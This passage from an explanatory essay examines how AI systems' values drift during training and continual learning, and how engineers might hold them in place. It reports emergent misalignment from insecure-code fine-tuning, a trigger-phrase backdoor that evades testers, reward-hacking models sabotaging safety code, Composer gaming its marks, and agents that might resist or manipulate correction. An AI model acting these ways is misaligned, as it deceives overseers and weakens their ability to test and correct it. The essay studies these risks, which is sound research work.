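Their explanation is that the two answers in a pair usually take almost the same stance and differ in things like length and tone. A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose that the log-probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of its features $\phi(y)$, such as how polite it is and what stance it takes. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, each DPO update then changes the weights in proportion to

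$$\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l).$$

If both answers oppose the death penalty, the stance feature cancels and its weight doesn't change. Similarly, if the robot's engineers only compare plans that end at the loading bay, they can make its plans more polite or concise without directly changing how much it favours the loading bay.

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one copy to prefer the supportive answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the results of applying DPO to the small Llama model already trained on WildChat, alongside that model's largest shift in any stance after training on ordinary preference data.

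| Topic | Ordinary data, largest shift | Supportive answers preferred, change in support | Opposing answers preferred, change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Immigration | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Climate change | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The model's values stayed stable after supervised fine-tuning largely because of the training data. The model would readily change its position on an issue once the responses in the training pairs expressed different views on it.

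The comparison between training methods is less convincing. On the synthetic data, DPO moved the models much further than SimPO did, and PPO hardly moved this Llama model at all. Bhatia and colleagues attribute these differences to the methods' formulas. PPO's, for instance, penalizes departures from the starting model. But they also ran DPO at twenty times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO. They varied the penalty's strength and other settings, but those tests don't show how much of the difference came from the learning rate. PPO also didn't always preserve the earlier stances. With another starting model, it raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54.

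Two models trained with DPO to prefer answers opposing racism scored higher on support for racism afterward, by 0.18 and 0.17. I doubt the models became more racist. GPT-4o may have classified answers that treated racism as a serious problem as supporting the "topic". Whatever the reason, a shift of nearly 0.2 in measured support doesn't always mean that the model's actual support changed in that direction.

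These were small models answering questions, so the results may not carry over to large models acting as agents. But Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others reporting that the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini also came mainly from supervised fine-tuning.

### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

In these experiments the models learned the stances in their training data. Training can also give a model a disposition that appears in situations the training never covered. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this partly to the training of "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality, during which it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them.

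The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. It also reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of the responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. So goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it, though a third of the mentions still came from outside it.

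Part of the reason is the ambiguity that the CoinRun agent faced when the coin was always next to the wall. The rewarded answers fitted two lessons equally well, "mention goblins when you are being Nerdy" and "mention goblins". Suppose the model has one weight for each lesson, both starting at zero. Every rewarded example raises both by the same amount, and outside the Nerdy personality the second weight still counts, so half of the effect carries over. (A real network has far more than two weights, so the share could be anything.)

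A feedback loop made the habit stronger. The model mentioned goblins more often, and some of its answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy whole answers, including quirks that nobody chose. In March OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the faulty reward, but the habit remained in the weights, and OpenAI used the context to suppress it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex still twice prohibited mentioning goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

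A fondness for goblins is a habit of style and hardly a value, but nobody intended it, it spread beyond the setting where training had rewarded it, and it lasted through several releases. A less visible disposition could have spread the same way, and it would have been much harder to notice than a habit people could detect by counting the word "goblin".

### When bad code leads to bad values

Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to requests for code with insecure code, without telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions chosen to show the effect, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans.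 The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, and the effect was much weaker in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

In a control experiment, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a class on computer security. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. So the effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it, which would be malicious if it gave insecure code unasked and helpful if the user had requested it. In another experiment, the insecure code appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present but behaved normally otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed it.

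Later work supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found a pattern of activity inside models with this problem that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made a model misbehave more, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. They also found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could restore a misaligned model. Pretraining on human text presumably gives a model many such personas, and fine-tuning on insecure code makes one of them more likely to appear.

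When a model infers a role from notes and instructions, as in the previous section, clearing the context would restore the old behaviour. The training here changes how likely each role is before the model has read anything, so clearing the context doesn't undo the change, and even Schulz and Scheuber would count it as lasting. But the model could still have shifted between dispositions it already had, which would explain why the change is so easy to reverse. The model also hadn't adopted consistently bad values, since it gave misaligned answers to only a fifth of the selected questions.

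Training the robot on a narrow fault might change how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose its logs contain many cases where it left a parcel outside a locked office and reported it as delivered. If the engineers train the robot on those logs to improve its routes, it may also become less honest about its battery, damage and collisions with people.

### The pull of pretraining

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) argues that this gives models a kind of elasticity, meaning that they resist moving away from their pretrained behaviour and return to it quickly when further training disturbs them.

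Their argument treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. Let $|D_1|$ be the size of the pretraining data and $|D_2|$ the size of the fine-tuning data. When the model trains on something new, its compression of each set changes, by amounts of size $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. Under their assumptions, roughly

$$\Delta_2\approx\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\,\Delta_1.$$

Ji and colleagues' theory predicts that if a model had a thousand times as much pretraining data as fine-tuning data, new training will affect what it learned from fine-tuning about a thousand times as much as what it learned from pretraining. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further under the same pull. The theory makes strong simplifying assumptions, so it is a better guide to which learning will change more than to how much more it will change.

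They also tested this by training models on up to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then on fewer examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour were better at it before the opposite training began, but at first they lost it faster. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

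Whether elasticity protects a value depends on where the model learned it. Ordinary kindness and dislike of cruelty appear throughout human writing, so a model that picked up a malicious character from a few thousand examples of bad code may easily become more decent again. Wang and colleagues' success with a few hundred good examples fits this, though it doesn't prove that elasticity was the cause. But much of the writing a model learns from simply answers the question asked, so a refusal to explain how to make a weapon depends mainly on later training. Elasticity would tend to undo that refusal. According to the Mint article, continual learning carries the same risk, since models seem more likely to forget their safety guardrails the more their weights change after release.

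Further training could preserve one of a robot's learned behaviors and erode another. Suppose engineers fine-tune the robot's language model on 2,000 examples of stopping for a person on the floor and staying until help arrives. The model already learned in pretraining that leaving an injured person is wrong, so the robot may still stop for people after a year of training on deliveries. Waiting for help even when parcels are overdue depends more on the 2,000 examples, so the robot would probably lose that behavior first.

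Elasticity can be reconciled with the finding in *Value Drifts* that stances from supervised fine-tuning largely survived the next stage of training. That stage included few pairs whose responses differed in those stances, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately trained on the opposite behaviour. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs with strongly opposed responses, DPO changed the stances too. Their method could also test whether, with equally strong data, a model moves back towards the stances it had before fine-tuning faster than it moves away from them, as elasticity implies it should.

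Elasticity pulls a model back only during further training, because the weights don't change unless someone updates them. It therefore matters more for a continually learning agent than for today's chatbots.

### Learning from its own experience

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the data, trained the model once and then measured the result. An agent that keeps learning would choose much of its own data, as the robot does when it keeps returning to the loading bay because it likes it there. In none of the experiments on stances or insecure code did the model's values affect what it was trained on next. The experiments show that values in the weights can change and how far a change can spread, but not whether months of ordinary work would push an agent's values steadily in one direction or back and forth with no lasting effect.

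Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the goblins and the insecure code as evidence of what could go wrong with continual learning, though they recognise that both came from deliberate, one-off training. They suspect that gradual learning gives such failures more chances to occur. That is plausible, but gradual learning also gives more chances to correct them. For example, users would soon complain to an agent trained on insecure code about the code it wrote.

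Mint describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a language model writes its own training notes and updates its weights with them. With this method, a model with a billion parameters went from solving none of a set of test puzzles to solving over 70 per cent. The experiment tested the model's skill at puzzles and did not measure its values.

Composer is the closest example in practice, since its users' responses to its work keep changing its weights. The published figures cover edits, complaints, speed and the two tricks it learned for avoiding bad marks. They don't cover whether it became, for example, less honest with its users over the same weeks. Composer also learns from all its users at once, so an office with unusual habits would have little effect on it. The receptionist would have more influence on a robot that trained only on data from its own building.

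The study I know of that most closely addresses values is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where some of those cheats worked, rewarding its successful attempts so that it learned from the results of its own actions. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved worse in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for an AI safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

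When told that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of its wider misbehaviour disappeared. This matches the control in Betley and colleagues' experiment, where training on insecure code did not cause wider misbehaviour if the user had asked for such code. In both cases, training on the same action could affect the model's values differently, depending on what the action implied about the agent.

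Even this study did not test continual learning after release. The researchers chose tasks that the model could cheat on, told it how to cheat, and stopped the training once they had their result. But the model's cheating resembles what Composer did when it sent broken commands to avoid a bad mark. Nobody has published a test of whether learning to send those commands changed anything else about Composer.

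## Can values be held in place while learning continues, and should they be?

Cursor could keep Composer from learning more bad habits by ending its training, but Composer would then also stop improving. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a similar choice about his hypothetical brain-like AI. He thinks it would have to learn about the world to get anything important done, but its designers could switch off the process that updates its desires.

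If they leave it on, specification gaming becomes increasingly likely, and the delivery robot might come to value a locked battery reading. If they switch it off, the robot keeps whatever desires its early experience happened to give it, and has to apply them to things it had no concept of at the time, such as wireless charging pads. Byrnes considers the dependence on early experience a minor problem and the new concepts a major one, and he doesn't claim to have a solution.

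### Stopping some updates and not others

The simplest compromise is to stop all updates to desires at the right moment. Engineers often end a network's training early because networks tend to learn the broad pattern in their data first and the noise later. Stopping early would also work for desires if the agent learned the intended desire first and the flawed versions afterwards.

Byrnes doubts that an AI would learn the value its designers intend before it learns to game its rewards. Suppose the designers want an AI that doesn't mislead people. "Don't mislead anyone" and "don't get caught misleading anyone" both require the AI to model what the other person believes, so the honest rule isn't obviously simpler. People react at once when they catch a lie, so the AI learns from its rewards not to get caught, and probably learns that first. If so, the designers could not get an honest AI by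 stopping the updates at the right moment.

He would rather stop particular updates in particular situations, and he thinks human compassion already works like this. He imagines an all-powerful being that offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. He would never meet them, and nobody would ever know. He would refuse, even after a long series of milder offers. But an AI rewarded during training only for what observers could see would gradually learn from such offers that secret harm leads to reward.

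In Byrnes's account, people learn what it is like for someone to suffer when their inborn detectors register that someone is there. At other times the learning rate drops to zero, but what they have learned still responds to the thought of a person. A formula for the robot makes the effect clearer. Let $c$ be the displeasure it expects from a plan that hurts someone, $s$ the displeasure its built-in circuits signal afterwards, and $m$ a switch that is 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise:

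$$c\leftarrow c+\alpha\,m\,(s-c)$$

Suppose $c$ starts at 10 and $\alpha=0.1$. If the switch were always on, $c$ would fall below 1 after 22 plans that hurt absent people without any signal. With the switch working, $c$ stays at 10 no matter how often the robot benefits from hurting people it can't see.

Byrnes calls this a simplification, and it remains a hypothesis about the brain. The arrangement can also preserve mistakes. If the thought of a spider sets off fear, and the brain treats that fear as confirmation, then seeing thousands of harmless garden spiders may not correct it. A designer who used such a switch would have to choose which experiences the agent should learn from.

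Another selective approach is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AI and edit the AI to strongly desire it. Other desires could keep changing, but none could become as strong. Byrnes proposed a version of this in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it, because the meaning of the concept could shift as the AI learned.

All these proposals assume that an engineer can distinguish a desire from the behaviour it causes. Byrnes wants to visit Paris but never has, so a record of his past behaviour might not show this desire. The distinction is much less clear in language models, and the methods researchers have tested mostly try to preserve a model's behaviour.

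### Penalties for departing from the past

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, describe the general aim as keeping a sum of three terms small. In simplified notation, the sum is

$$L=P_{\text{now}}+\lambda D_{\text{past}}-\gamma M_{\text{past}}.$$

The term $P_{\text{now}}$ measures how badly the model satisfies people's present preferences. $D_{\text{past}}$ measures how far its policy has moved from earlier policies that people had approved, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. $M_{\text{past}}$ is an optional term, weighted by $\gamma$, that rewards the model for drawing on a memory of earlier preferences. If $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are zero, the model follows the latest preferences, however far this moves it from earlier policies. If $\lambda$ is very large, the model hardly changes.

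The penalty can apply to the model's outputs or to its weights. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) does the latter. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, write its penalty as

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2,$$

where $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the value of weight $i$ after safety training and $F_i$ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on that weight.

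The robot on loan to another building started with weights of 6 for fast charging and 6 for being beside a lift. Visits to dead docks beside lifts then reduced the second weight, $w_2$, towards 0. With EWC, $w_2$ instead settles at the value that minimizes $\tfrac12w_2^2+\tfrac12\lambda F(w_2-6)^2$.

| Strength of the penalty, $\lambda F$ | Estimate for a dead dock (correct value 0) | Estimate for the loading bay (correct value 12) |
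|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 11.4 |

A stronger penalty protects the old preference only by making the robot more wrong about the new docks.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested both kinds of penalty on language models. They trained three models on harmless data in four stages: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each stage they measured how many harmful requests succeeded. The table gives averages over the four stages.

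| Training method | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |

The output penalty made almost no difference. EWC helped one model a good deal, but on a second set of harmful requests it left Llama slightly worse off than ordinary training did (31.0 against 27.8 per cent). One likely reason for the weak results is that a penalty preserves only what it measures. Comparing the old and new models on mathematics problems, for example, reveals little about how either would respond to a request for a weapon.

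### Replaying old examples

*Replay* mixes examples of the old behaviour into the new training. For the robot on loan, this works better than a penalty. If the robot rehearses a few remembered visits to the loading bay, learning moves its weights to 12 and 0, which fit both buildings.

Alssum and colleagues compared six continual-learning methods that a company could use to keep its models safe when customers fine-tune them on their own data. Dark Experience Replay was the most successful across three tasks and three families of models. It stores harmful prompts with the safe model's numerical outputs, and penalises the new model for departing from them. It outperformed the other methods even when the customer's data contained harmful examples.

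Replay can mean two quite different things, though, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated them. They trained models on programming, summaries of German news and science questions, in different orders. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they added the same 500 old ones every time: 350 harmful prompts with refusals, and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. One version of the training taught the model to produce the stored answers. The other taught it to match the original model's numerical outputs. Written as a single loss, the training minimises

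$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{answers}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{outputs}},$$

and setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero switches off one kind of replay.

Teaching Mistral-7B the stored answers left the share of harmful requests it fulfilled 51.1 percentage points lower than in the original model. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous by 53.4 points. Matching the old outputs changed the two figures by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. Llama showed the same contrast. Scores on the three tasks stayed similar when the researchers combined the two kinds of replay, so a customer who tested only those skills would not have noticed the extra refusals.

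Only the version that matches the original model's outputs holds its disposition in place. The original Mistral must have fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests for that rate to fall by 51 points, and matching its outputs preserved most of this fault. Teaching it refusals made it much more cautious. Engineers who use replay therefore have to decide whether to preserve the original model's behavior or replace it with behavior they prefer.

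Keeping the model's internal activity the same is no substitute for that decision. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's activity. In Mistral, training the model to match its old outputs kept this direction closer to the original than training it on stored answers did, but the model trained on stored answers fulfilled fewer harmful requests. In Llama, the model trained on stored answers mostly kept refusing even after Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the direction. Preserving internal activity can also interfere with learning. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) studied small networks trained on images and simple cognitive tasks. They found that anchoring an old internal representation reduced its drift but made the network worse at learning later tasks.

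Replay also needs suitable examples. Developers rarely publish the data they used for safety training, even when they publish the model. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) report that substitute examples written by language models greatly reduced the loss of safety. But any set of examples covers only some of the behaviour that needs to be kept. If none of them includes a person lying on the floor, the robot won't rehearse how to respond to one, which is the habit its engineers would most regret losing.

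### Leaving out the examples that cause drift

Bach and colleagues took another approach, which was to ask which new examples did the damage. For each example they calculated

$$G_i=\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L(x_i,y_i;\theta)\rVert_2,$$

the strength with which it would pull on the model's weights. They then discarded the examples with unusually high or low error and trained on the fifth of each batch whose pull was closest to the median.

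With this filter, harmful requests succeeded 10.2 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5, 18.3 per cent on Llama 3.1 and 6.0 per cent on Qwen3. These rates were lower than either penalty achieved on any of the models. Compared with ordinary training, average performance on the new tasks was about the same on Llama and better on the other two. The filter needed no safety examples, but it increased computation by 51 per cent. Merely capping the size of each update protected Qwen2.5 much less, so the choice of training examples mattered as well as the size of the updates.

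The examples with the strongest effect on the models were harmless, and most were questions with very short answers, which clashed with the models' habit of explaining themselves at length. Models trained on them also moved back towards their pretrained behaviour, which fits the elasticity that Ji and colleagues described. A person checking the training data for objectionable content would have passed these examples.

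Filtering limits how much new experience can change the model, however useful that experience might be, without specifying any behaviour to preserve. A delivery robot trained this way would probably not learn from its first encounter with a person on the floor, since nothing in its earlier deliveries would have prepared it for one. A filter that prevents accidental drift could therefore also remove the experiences an agent most needs to learn from.

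### Constraints outside the part that learns

Engineers can also place a limit outside the part of the system that learns. In *shielding*, a separate program checks each action and blocks any that would break a stated rule. For example, the motor controller might cap the robot's speed at walking pace near people. The limit then holds even if the robot comes to value speed above everything else.

This is the firmest of the methods, but it keeps only behaviour constant, and only behaviour that someone can define in advance. An engineer can define a top speed in terms of wheel rotations, but would find flattering the receptionist much harder to define. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that shielding and similar methods need a formal description of the task that doesn't transfer cleanly to general-purpose models.

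Chen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which some layers of a network hold the safety constraints and never change, while small add-on modules learn what users find helpful. They present this as a promising but untested direction. If the modules feed into the frozen layers, learning could still weaken the constraints. A frozen layer that makes a robot stop for a person will do so only as long as the layers before it keep representing people in the same way.

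### Testing where a system is heading

None of these methods guarantees that values will stay the same, so engineers also need to check whether the values have changed. Testing the system after every update would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user. They propose testing the paths such systems can take as they learn.

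Before release, testers would put copies of a system through long simulated histories. Some histories would be scripted, some would involve simulated users who react to what the system does, and in others the system would choose its own next task. At intervals, the testers would switch off learning and measure the copy's abilities and tendencies. They could then estimate how often ordinary use led to a bad result and how hard an attacker would have to work to produce the same result.

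The engineers would also use the records to train a monitor. Each record pairs a system's state and its next experiences with its later behaviour, so the monitor could learn to predict behaviour from state and experiences. After the system's release, the monitor would warn the engineers if it predicted that a copy would behave undesirably, or if it could no longer predict that copy's behaviour.

There is evidence that the order in which a model learns tasks affects the result. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the loss of safety depended on the order of the three tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a model on one set of tasks in two different orders, and it ended with an average score of 34 in one case and 56 in the other.

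Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that forecasting may fail in two ways. Some learning systems may be chaotic, like the weather, so tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two nearly identical robots doubled every week, measuring their starting states a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only ten weeks. A system may also have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour it settles into and rarely leaves. Testers who started every simulation near one attractor would learn nothing about the others.

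The delivery robot already has two attractors. If two copies with different estimates for a dock make the same visits, each visit shrinks the gap between their estimates by a tenth, so learning alone makes them more alike. But the copies also choose which dock to visit. One extra failed visit made one copy switch permanently to the third floor, while the other returned to the repaired loading bay.

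Rare outcomes are particularly easy to miss. If one history in a thousand leads a robot to a bad attractor, a thousand simulated histories have a 37 per cent chance of containing no such case. A company that then sold 10,000 robots should expect about ten to reach a bad attractor. A system might also behave differently if it recognised the simulation as a test.

Pacchiardi and colleagues hope that developers will choose ways of learning that are easier to forecast. They suggest update rules that make systems with different histories converge, limits on how much experience a system can accumulate before someone checks it, and circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a cautious version of this for robots. Each robot records its successes, failures and human takeovers. Engineers use these records to train a new version offline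 and release it only after it passes its tests. The robot's policy doesn't change between releases, so the tests remain valid, but the engineers would lose this advantage if every robot had its own version. The tests also cover only what the testers thought to measure.

### The case for fixed values and the case against

The best practical argument for keeping values fixed is that safety tests depend on it. If engineers test a robot this year, the results help the people who share a building with it next year only if it still has the dispositions the engineers tested. Engineers also have to get fixed values right only once. If the values keep changing, they have to stay right through each change, and there is little reason to expect an artificial agent's values to change in ways people would like without guidance.

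Every value someone holds comes from their history. Some people find it odd to defend a value held only because of that history, but if this were a reason to give the value up, it would apply to every other value too.

The first reason not to fix an agent's values is that they may be wrong. If engineers froze the robot's values while it valued green lamps, they would make that mistake permanent. They might also fix a mistake that hardly anyone recognises at the time. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that before the eighteenth century very few people objected to slavery, even though many saw slaves suffer every day. The reader thought much of the change came from culture and deliberate reasoning, not from compassion towards people who were present. An agent whose values were fixed in 1700 would presumably still accept slavery.

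We call this change progress partly because we judge it by the values it produced. But many people in 1700 already valued compassion and fairness, and opponents of slavery could appeal to both. A designer who prevents all value change also prevents changes that extend what an agent already cares about.

Fixed values also don't settle what to do when legitimate demands conflict. Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting an old norm from a conflict between two norms that both still apply, and say most current methods deal only with forgetting. A hospital that borrows the robot may want it to give way to every trolley, while the office wants parcels delivered on time. Somebody has to decide whether new preferences override old ones, whether safety always comes first, and whether different norms should apply in different places. The robot would still face these problems if it stopped learning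 altogether. Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a system after training only delays the problem of a changing world.

How good the values were at the start and how well people can correct them later both matter here. As a crude model, suppose the robot's values are good at release with probability $p$. If they never change, that probability never changes either. If the robot keeps learning, suppose good values go bad with probability $d$ each year and people correct bad ones with probability $k$. In the long run, the values are then good for a share

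$$\frac{k}{k+d}$$

of the time. With $p=0.9$ and $d=0.05$, continued change does better than fixity only if $k$ is above 0.45. The model leaves out how much harm bad values do before anyone notices, which could easily decide the matter. But it explains why two people who agree about how fast values drift can still disagree about freezing them, if one has more faith in the engineers who made the robot and the other in those who will maintain it.

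### Accepting correction

*Corrigibility*, the disposition to accept correction, is a third aim besides fixing values and letting them change. A corrigible robot might value green lamps today, but it wouldn't hide this problem from its engineers and would let them retrain it tomorrow. In the crude model, corrigibility raises $k$, so it is most useful to people who doubt that they got the values right.

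Making a robot willing to accept correction doesn't remove the need for stability, because that willingness also has to survive further learning. If it fades while the robot's other values go wrong, the engineers lose their means of repair just when they need it. A capable agent might also resist changes to its other values to protect them. So a designer who wants most values to remain open to change still has to hold at least the willingness to accept correction in place.

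It is also unclear what the designer would be holding in place. Byrnes lists corrigibility among the fuzzy concepts that may become ambiguous in unfamiliar situations. His example is an AI that considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. The person might later be grateful, but the AI would be changing the preferences that a corrigible AI is supposed to respect. An AI might settle such cases in a way that no engineer intended, and then accept correction in name while influencing the people who correct it.

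### Settling for bounded alignment

Minai thinks designers should stop hoping for perfect control and settle for bounded alignment, meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. Designers would then hold a machine to no higher standard than a well-behaved person or a trained animal.

Minai's reason is a trade-off between safety and performance. Safety attributes include obedience, honesty, transparency and concern for others. Performance attributes include autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning, and he claims that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all thirteen on his list. But an agent with these attributes could also deceive, disobey and cause harm, and over a long life it could lose its "factory settings" through dilution or by choice.

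The argument supports the claim that safety can't be guaranteed better than the claim that it must decline as ability grows. A good accountant has to understand fraud, which makes her able to commit it but not more likely to. Of the performance attributes, only lifelong learning directly threatens the safety attributes, because it can change what an agent is disposed to do as well as what it is able to do. Minai's list of requirements also looks too demanding, since a delivery robot can be quite useful without much imagination.

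To make good dispositions last, Minai would teach them in stages. He compares today's usual method, which trains a powerful model first and corrects its behaviour afterwards, to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He has similar doubts about Anthropic's practice of basing a model's values on a written constitution, because its writers can cover only what they can imagine. Children learn not to have tantrums long before they can do much damage, and owners house-train a dog while its choices are still simple. In the same way, an artificial agent would learn values suited to its abilities at each stage, and those values would keep limiting its choices as it became more capable. Minai would also build in some features that can't change, provided they don't reduce performance too much.

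The elasticity experiments give this idea some indirect support, since models retained the effects of pretraining better than those of later fine-tuning. But bad early lessons would last as well as good ones, a drawback staged teaching shares with any other way of holding values in place. Minai accepts that values learned this way could still fail under stress or bad influence, as people's values do.

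A more serious objection is that human standards may be too weak for machines that people can copy. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and one in 100,000 is unacceptable. It does something unacceptable about once every 100 days, which many employers would put up with in a person. A million copies would do 10,000 unacceptable things a day. People's failings are also fairly independent, because people grow up in different homes. When one nurse is cruel, a colleague usually steps in. Copies of one agent share their flaws, so if one is cruel, the copy working beside it may be cruel too. If the copies learn separately, they become less alike, but then people can learn less about the rest by testing one.

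Minai notes that such agents could easily replicate their minds, and he expects millions or billions of them, although he also expects them to be extremely diverse. He doubts that people could test or control so many, and concludes that we must either live with the risk or hope that true artificial general intelligence never arrives. His standard could still account for these numbers if it limited the total harm done by all the copies. A million copies would each have to be 10,000 times as reliable as a person to do no more total harm than a hundred human workers.
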